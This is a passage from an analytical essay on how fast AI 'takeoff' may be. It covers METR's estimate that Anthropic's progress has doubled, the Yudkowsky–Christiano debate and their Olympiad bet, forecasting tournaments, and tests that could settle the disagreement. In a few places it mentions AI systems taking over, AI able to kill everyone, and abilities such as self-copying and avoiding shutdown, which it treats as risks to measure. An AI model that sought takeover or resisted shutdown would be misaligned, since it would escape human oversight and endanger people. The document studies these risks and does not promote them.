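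The acceleration of 2026 tested both methods. The model did somewhat better because it gave the acceleration a probability of a few per cent, while a straight line fitted to earlier progress allows for none. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and these put the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher at February 2027. Extrapolating research taste linearly gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI was helping them gave mid-2028.

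The February date deserves the least trust of these. It rests on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, in which several parameters probably had extreme values at once. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

For the next year or so, the most sensible forecast is probably a trend in some direct measure of AI's contribution to research, with a model as a check on inputs that are about to change. As AI does more of the research, the model should get more weight and the trend less, because the trend describes a process that is ending. Neither deserves much weight for the period after AI has replaced human researchers. Forecasts of that period rest on each forecaster's opinion about *r* and the generation time, and so about how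 quickly returns diminish, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008.

### Why the models give a fast but continuous takeoff

Most of these simulations produce a takeoff that lasts from several months to several years, with no sudden jump. Feedback makes the takeoff fast, but it stays continuous because AI takes over research tasks a few at a time, compute grows steadily, ideas get harder to find, and new models take time to train. A continuous equation with smooth inputs can give a very steep curve, but capability still passes through every intermediate level.

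The continuity in these models is therefore mostly an assumption, and people who expect a discontinuity have no reason to accept it as evidence. Byrnes expects a different learning algorithm that does nothing impressive until it is nearly complete, and these models don't represent such a discovery. Kokotajlo has wondered whether to include new methods as a yearly chance that the slope will change. That would allow sudden changes of pace, but their frequency would be the modeller's guess. Kokotajlo also suspects that if AGI takes longer to arrive, takeoff will be extremely fast, because so much compute will have accumulated by then and the first methods to work will use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. Byrnes makes a related argument about spare hardware.

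Even in a continuous model, AI can go from helping researchers to surpassing them within a year, so seeing this happen would not by itself show that Yudkowsky was right. Christiano now expects something close to this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's assessment, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

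## Why shared evidence has not produced agreement

Yudkowsky and Christiano, like everyone who follows the argument, have watched the same language models improve since their 2021 debate. The acceleration of 2026 moved some forecasters' dates for AGI by years, but few people seem to have switched camps, partly because of arithmetic.

### One observation and two starting points

Suppose that Anna gives a continuous takeoff a probability of 90 per cent and Ben gives it 10 per cent. When they learn something new, Bayes's rule tells each of them how far to move:

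*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more probable an observation is if takeoff will be continuous than if it will be sudden. Anna starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of continuous takeoff, and Ben starts with odds of 1 to 9. After they see something twice as probable under continuity, Anna's odds become 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent, and Ben's become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. The table adds further independent observations of the same strength.

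| Observations | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 95% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 47% |
| 4 | 99% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 93% |

Ben needs four such observations to get past even odds and seven to get past 90 per cent. Both he and Anna update correctly, but her odds stay 81 times his because each observation doubles both. Shared evidence can even widen the gap in percentages. Two people who start at 45 and 1 per cent also have odds that differ by a factor of 81, and an observation eight times as probable under continuity as under a sudden takeoff moves them to 87 and 7 per cent.

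Independent observations are also hard to find. Rising investment in AI, longer time horizons and a growing number of customers all follow largely from the success of language models. Someone who treats them as three independent observations, each favoring one view 2 to 1, multiplies their odds on that view by 8, when the right factor may be little more than 2.

People who expect a continuous takeoff expect companies to invest heavily in AI well before superintelligence arrives. The scenario Greenblatt criticises, in which a small team suddenly builds a superintelligence, implies almost nothing about investment. Companies have invested heavily, and Greenblatt treats this as roughly 2-to-1 evidence for a slower takeoff. He adds that it makes little difference to anyone who was very confident beforehand. Someone who gave the small-team scenario 90 per cent would drop to 82. Greenblatt gives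 it about 3 per cent, so without the investment he would presumably be at about 6.

The 2-to-1 figure is his judgement. It would be right, for example, if today's spending had an 80 per cent chance of happening if takeoff will be continuous and a 40 per cent chance if it will be sudden. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff could argue for an even weaker ratio, since companies might well spend hundreds of billions on systems that never become AGI.

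### Why smooth years count for so little

If a jump can happen only near human level, the years before it look much the same as they would in a continuous world. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a jump each year. A year without one then had a 95 per cent chance on his view and a 100 per cent chance on Anna's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. Ten smooth years give a ratio of 1.67, which is weaker evidence than Greenblatt's single observation and raises Ben's credence in Anna's view from 10 to about 16 per cent. If Ben thinks no jump can happen until someone finds a missing algorithm, the smooth years before that have a ratio of exactly 1 and give him no reason to change his mind.

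Byrnes is in roughly this position, so the steady improvement of language models gives him little evidence. Yudkowsky's view is easier to challenge, because he expected AI to have little economic effect before the end. Greenblatt cites this expectation as one reason the investment counts as evidence.

People who expect a late jump cannot gain confidence in that view from years of smooth AI progress. Their confidence has to come from arguments about brains, evolution and algorithms, so the debate keeps returning to those subjects.

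Fast progress also does little to separate the camps. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Christiano would expect such a speedup if AI gradually takes over AI research, but it is also compatible with a much sharper rise to follow. Both camps can take it as evidence that takeoff may be close, but it is much weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be continuous or sudden.

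### Kulveit's deep priors

None of this explains why Ben started at 10 per cent. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit suspects that such expectations come from how people do mathematics. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network trained on "a whole lifetime of STEM reasoning", which one more data point will hardly change. He adds that clever people can usually reinterpret an awkward observation to fit. As an example, he sees very little progress between Christiano's 2018 essay and the 2021 debate, despite years of discussion. One reader objected that the two men had probably not discussed takeoff speeds in the meantime, which weakens the example.

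Kulveit finds that people who assume one discontinuity usually assume others, though logic doesn't require it. Someone could consistently expect a smooth takeoff and a sudden leap in AI's generality. In a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, Kulveit counts 13 numbered points that depend heavily on discontinuity.

A reader disputed that count. Even if capability rises smoothly, there is a point at which AI becomes able to kill everyone, and another at which people can use AI for an action drastic enough to end the danger. Yudkowsky claims that the first point comes earlier, which could be true without any jump. Kulveit replied that thinking in terms of single decisive actions is one of the habits that make people see discontinuities everywhere. He would rather steer towards a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. The reader doubted that this was realistic, because people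 would have to build defences against plagues, hacking and many other threats before an AI could use any of them.

If one deep intuition settled everything, few people would hold mixed views. Several of the best-known participants do.

| | Expects gradual change in | Expects or allows abrupt change in |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI capability | The pace of the world economy |
| Hanson | AI research, through many small advances | World growth, which could reach a doubling in weeks or months |
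| Byrnes | Language models | The brain-like algorithm that he expects to replace them |
| Greenblatt | The approach to AGI | Capability, with a 20 per cent chance of a jump worth two years of progress |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The spread of AI through society | Capability, which their thesis allows |

Greenblatt also thinks takeoff could be very fast without a jump. He can easily imagine that around the level of AGI, a tenfold increase in effective compute will add four to six standard deviations of human ability, several times what it adds now. AI would then pass through the whole human range in months, or perhaps weeks.

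These cases count against the idea that a single intuition lies behind every opinion. They are weaker evidence against Kulveit's milder claim of a strong correlation, because people who publish detailed views are the most likely to have thought about each quantity separately. The priors are also not completely fixed, since Ngo changed his mind about how much can be inferred from human evolution.

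### Attempts at persuasion

Several experiments have tested whether discussion leads people to agree about AI, though most were about its dangers rather than the shape of takeoff. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) took part in a tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

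The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, ran a closer follow-up study in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

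| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point fall was partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the worried group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. A typical sceptic would need nearly eight independent observations, each doubling the odds, to reach the worried group's forecast.

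The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer. The best they found that mattered to both sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap. The institute points out that a question able to settle a large disagreement is unlikely to exist, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. It found moderate evidence that the two sides had not misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

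Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics giving a median probability of 90 per cent and the worried group 88 per cent. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to concern what happens after AI reaches roughly human level, which bears directly on takeoff.

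The institute traced this partly to different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The others started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived, and were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. This resembles the choice between ordinary technology and human evolution as a precedent. The study is limited because it was small and the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly.

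Later results have not settled who was right. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. Across four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. These averages suggest that the results favour the experts' forecasts by roughly 2.5 to 1. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Participants' accuracy on all the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so a good short-term record gives little guidance about whose long-term forecasts to trust.

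In a small pilot study closer to the question of takeoff, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups gave 20.5 and 18 per cent, which closed most of the gap.

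The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters started so low that theirs barely changed in absolute terms. Tripling the estimates, for example, would raise 18 per cent to 54 per cent, but 0.5 per cent to only 1.5 per cent.

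Experience outside the laboratory has had a little more effect. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how much AI would matter by 2040. On its scale, credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Still, 74 per cent of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

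The AI debate may not be unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents whether the experience had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 per cent said it had, 24 per cent said it had not, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but many better understood when each theory holds.

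### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, studies disagreement through what guests say on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. Its current version covers the first 493 episodes, up to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared and combined the results, which produced 1,943 conclusions about AI. The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, found 7,526 pairs that truly disagreed, and looked for the premise at the root of each disagreement.

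| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers mostly agreed about facts and values but disagreed about mechanisms and the future. In the paper's main example, Yann LeCun thinks gradual development will keep AI manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. One root of their disagreement is whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four other disagreements follow from it.

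Two human reviewers accepted 196 of a sample of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. But the method analyses the reasons people give in conversation, which may not be the ones that convinced them. The thousands of pairs are also built from a much smaller number of arguments, so they aren't thousands of separate disagreements.

The paper suggests that people who disagree about forecasts can update their views as evidence accumulates. That works only if their forecasts predict different things before the event that matters, and in the takeoff debate they often don't.

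### Definitions, vague predictions and social circles

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* illustrates the effect of wording with a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The word "takeoff" is also ambiguous, because people measure it by capability, economic growth or the time between milestones. In the pilot study, the experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters disagreed about what it implied.

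RAND concludes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The 2023 collaboration supports this, because its participants forecast the same carefully defined event and their forecasts still ended far apart. *Why They Disagree* attributes only about 4 per cent of the root disagreements over existential risk to definitions.

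Vague predictions make agreement harder because they let each side choose its own likelihood ratio after seeing the result. Suppose Anna is 90 per cent confident that takeoff will be continuous, and Ben is 10 per cent confident. If Anna treats an observation as 4-to-1 evidence for continuity and Ben treats it as 2-to-1 evidence for a jump, her confidence rises to 97 per cent and his falls to 5. AlphaGo had something like this effect on Yudkowsky and Christiano.

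Reinterpreting evidence after the fact can be reasonable, because someone with strong independent reasons for a view should scrutinize an observation that seems to contradict it. But other people can't tell this apart from stubbornness unless the person said beforehand what they expected to see.

People are also influenced by their peers. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably sensible, because when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, it suggests that something surprising has happened. It could also be conformity, and the study could not separate the two explanations. The worried participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, so some of them may have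 had the same influences, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

Ridicule can discourage people from examining a view. Byrnes says that most AI safety researchers no longer ask whether the old scenario, in which a small team suddenly builds a superintelligence, is true, and instead laugh that anyone ever believed it. Greenblatt still discusses the scenario. He says that in a formal forecast he would probably raise his 3 per cent estimate slightly, out of deference to people who find it more likely.

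## Observations that could change minds

Anna and Ben, who gave a continuous takeoff chances of 90 and 10 per cent, would converge sooner if they looked for events that one of them expects and the other doesn't. Suppose Anna gives an event an 80 per cent chance and Ben gives it 20. Their odds should then move by a factor of 4, towards Anna's view if it happens and towards Ben's if it doesn't. If they had given it 16 and 8 per cent, their odds would move by a factor of only 2 if it happened and about 1.1 (92 ÷ 84) if it didn't.

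Both sides also have to agree on the measure beforehand, and someone outside the AI companies has to be able to check it. The result has to come while people can still act on it. Most proposed tests fail at least one of these requirements.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on one test: whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) explains that the AI had to be built before the contest and win under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16, which Christiano treated as 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

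Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation instead of money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If one did, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that onlookers should double the weight they gave his judgement relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would get an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a language model that had solved the same five problems from the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. According to Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's researchers said their model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

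The result settled little about takeoff, partly because a factor-of-two update is small. Someone who had trusted Christiano's judgement nine times as much as Yudkowsky's should now trust it four and a half times as much. Christiano thought that neither man had studied the question carefully enough to justify even that update.

The bet also tested little of what they disagreed about. Christiano had expected smooth progress in fields where many people work and a lot of money is at stake, but few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and he thought that he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods. Even so, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30 to 50 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He reasoned that a win would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress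 more than the slow scaling of models does. That reasoning looks weaker now, because the medals went to language models from two companies that had been scaling them for years.

The medal also depended partly on luck, since slightly different problems could have changed it without any change in the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved.

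Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a better bet, especially one on something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky had named three events that seemed more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, companies spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the main danger from AI, so only economic growth remained as a possible bet.

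### When AI does the research

The most closely watched test today is how much AI research AI can do and whether this speeds up progress. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes that planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds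 that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day.

These figures measure what goes into research, and automating the inputs need not speed up the output. Suppose that AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people do, while people do the rest at the old speed. If the steps have to follow one another, the whole process speeds up by

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

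If AI does half the work of research ten times as fast, research overall goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would only double in speed. Computing power is a further limit, because a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run.

In a September report on research acceleration, OpenAI calculated that agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, but warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't match such numbers. The tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The outputs section of OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers lines of code, experiments and an index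 of model capability. Only the index measures the goal of the research, which is a better model, since code and experiments are inputs to that goal.

METR tried to measure the output directly in an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic that included about fifteen staff interviews. Its main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimate's main weaknesses. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

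METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The gap between inputs and output is large even if METR is right. Cotra estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double:

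1. Progress comes from better software and from more compute. If compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a gain of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
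3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, she puts the necessary gain in labour at around 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. This is encouragingly close to Cotra's figure of 10, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible. By her figures, a tenfold increase in research labour doubles progress.

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the finding changed his view of how soon takeoff might start. Both camps can explain a faster pace, so to tell the camps apart, forecasters would have to track the share of work automated together with the speed of progress. In the formula above, if AI works 100 times as fast as people, going from 90 to 100 per cent automation raises the speed-up from 9 times to 100 times. Gradual automation can therefore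 look like a sudden jump at the end, and the two camps would need to agree beforehand that such a rise counts as continuous.

Anthropic did set a threshold in advance. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause of the speedup. The company said in its stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

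### Choosing experiments

One part of research that seemed hard to automate is deciding which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 AI models released since 2023 worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the scores. Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the best expert score on each problem.

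Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert attempt. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

That looks like a sharp bend just as AI passed human level. But Sherburn found no break in the trend of the models' final scores, which have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns to compute might explain the difference. Suppose doubling the compute at first adds 10 points to an expert's score, but later adds only 2. A model's 10-point gain would then match one doubling of compute (a factor of 2) early on, but five doublings (a factor of 32) later. Steady gains in score would appear as accelerating gains in efficiency, so the camps would have to choose one of the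 two measures before seeing the data.

TasteVal supports a forecast that people can check soon. If efficiency keeps doubling every 3 months, the best model of October 2027 will be about 37 times as efficient as the experts. At the older rate, it will be about 4 times as efficient. Sherburn's interval for the recent doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, gives a range of 12 to 300 times, all well above 4. The result would show how fast research skill is growing, which matters to both camps, but it would be weaker evidence about a jump.

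The benchmark leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to this by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 per cent. If this kind of judgement is automated last, the speed-up could be limited for some time and then increase fairly suddenly.

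### A single large idea, or a small computer

Greenblatt's threshold for a jump, two years of progress or about 400 times the effective compute, is also a usable test. He gives such a jump a 10 per cent chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research. Suppose someone else gives it 60 per cent. If the jump happens before then, the odds should shift by a factor of 6 towards the second person's view (60 ÷ 10). If AI fully automates AI research without one, they should shift by a factor of 2.25 towards Greenblatt's (90 ÷ 40).

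No publicly known advance has met the threshold. METR's main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year, which puts it about a year ahead of the old trend. The gain came over several models. The public models alone might suggest a single step at the Mythos models, but Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

Secrecy makes this test hard to check, because a company would want to hide an idea worth two years of progress. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Christiano accepted that outsiders may see a sudden jump where people inside a project saw steady improvement, but he thought this was becoming rarer.

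The camps would also have to agree on which field the idea belongs to. One reader of the 2021 exchange imagined a small group reaching powerful AI through an invention, Technology X. Christiano's defenders could then say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so his rule about crowded fields still held. Christiano came close to a usable definition when he answered that he would be surprised if a technology that few people worked on rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task that many people care about, even one as broad as making money.

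A new method that succeeds with very little compute could also change minds. Greenblatt's small-team scenario ends in superintelligence, so nobody could use it as a warning. A weaker version of it would be a method that runs on the same budget of fewer than 32 H100 chips, doesn't learn by imitating human text, and matches language models at a difficult skill, such as mastering a programming language it has never seen. This would be strong evidence for Byrnes's claim that a brain-like algorithm needs little hardware, and it would shift Greenblatt's view, since he expects early versions to be expensive. No such result is publicly known as of December 2026.

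### If language models stall

The commenter who wanted to bring Greenblatt's date forward to 2030 or 2032 was in effect proposing a deadline for language models to automate AI research.

At the end of 2026, events suggest that language models will succeed in automating AI research. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If this happens, Byrnes will have been wrong about how far language models can go, although language models might still discover the algorithm he has in mind.

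A failure would be weaker evidence about takeoff than it seems. Greenblatt's figures imply at most about a 29 per cent chance of a two-year jump on other routes to AGI, so someone who accepted them would still expect a continuous takeoff. The failure would not surprise Byrnes or give him a reason to change his mind.

### Evidence that comes too late

Christiano's economic test, whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, distinguishes the two men's views well but may not give an answer in time. Output would have to grow about 19 per cent a year to double in four years, and it now grows a little under 3 per cent. One participant in a later forum discussion was willing to bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's prediction would fail, because AI was becoming more capable much faster than it was producing economic value.

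Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on whether takeoff would be sudden. Yudkowsky would win if the economy grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before, or if it became clear that AI research was accelerating too quickly to leave time for four years of growth. Christiano admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because he would have to pay just before the end of the world. Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 in any other way.

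Most of the discontinuity camp's predictions have the same problem. If Yudkowsky is right about world output, or Byrnes about the short gap between an unimpressive system and superintelligence, the tests that would confirm their views will stay negative until nearly the end. Bettors can get around this by having the optimist pay upfront and receive a larger sum if the world survives, but there is no similar way to get the evidence early.

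Forecasters therefore need to look at smaller events that come before superintelligence. Small-scale results from rival methods are the most promising. Researchers could train a new kind of system and a language model at several modest sizes, then compare how quickly each improves with compute and data. Christiano expects a new method to start out worse than the old one but improve faster. If he is right, researchers could see from the two curves that the new method was going to overtake the old one. Such a comparison would have been informative in 2017, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already growing with compute.

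The comparison could also support Byrnes if a rival method did nothing useful in some limited field, such as controlling a robot or playing unfamiliar video games, and then overtook every other method within weeks of one further improvement. That would be a small version of the takeoff he expects, in a field where a sudden advance does little harm. If rival methods instead improved bit by bit and became useful along the way, his claim that partial versions achieve little would look less plausible. Either outcome would be imperfect evidence, since some algorithms work well only at large scale, and a limited field may behave differently from general intelligence.

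A second early test uses forecasts that companies already make. Anthropic gave METR access to its predictions of a future model's scores. If companies published how far such predictions missed, outsiders would learn every few months how predictable new models are, and a jump is roughly an advance that was not predictable. A model that beat its developer's forecast by more than a year of progress would support the discontinuity camp. If the errors stayed small while AI took over the research, that would support Christiano's view, though it would be little evidence about an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

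| Measure | Threshold | Whom it would move | December 2026 | When the answer would come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI does, and speed of progress | Over half automated, with progress speeding up | Yudkowsky if speed rises gradually with the share; Christiano if it leaps at the end | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI; progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed | Partly now |
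| Effective compute gained from one idea | 400-fold | Christiano and Greenblatt | No known case | Two years before superintelligence at most, if Byrnes is right |
| Compute that a new method needs | Matches language models at a hard skill with under 32 H100s | Christiano and Greenblatt | No known case | Possibly very late |
| Whether language models automate AI research | Not fully by 2030–2032 | Failure: people who expect them to reach AGI. Success: Byrnes | Open, with trends pointing to success | Success perhaps by 2028, failure only after 2030 |
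| World output | Doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Yudkowsky if it does, Christiano if it doesn't | Doubles about every 25 years | Too late if Yudkowsky is right |
| Progress of rival methods at small scale | Steady gains, or a sudden lead in one field | Byrnes if steady, Christiano if sudden | Researchers could start now | Early |
| Companies' forecasts of their next models | A model beats its forecast by a year of progress | Christiano if it happens | Companies hold the forecasts privately | Every few months |

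Both sides have given probabilities for only a few of these tests. Greenblatt and Christiano have given probabilities for several, but Yudkowsky gave none for the four-year doubling, so nobody can yet calculate how far the result of that test should shift anyone's view.
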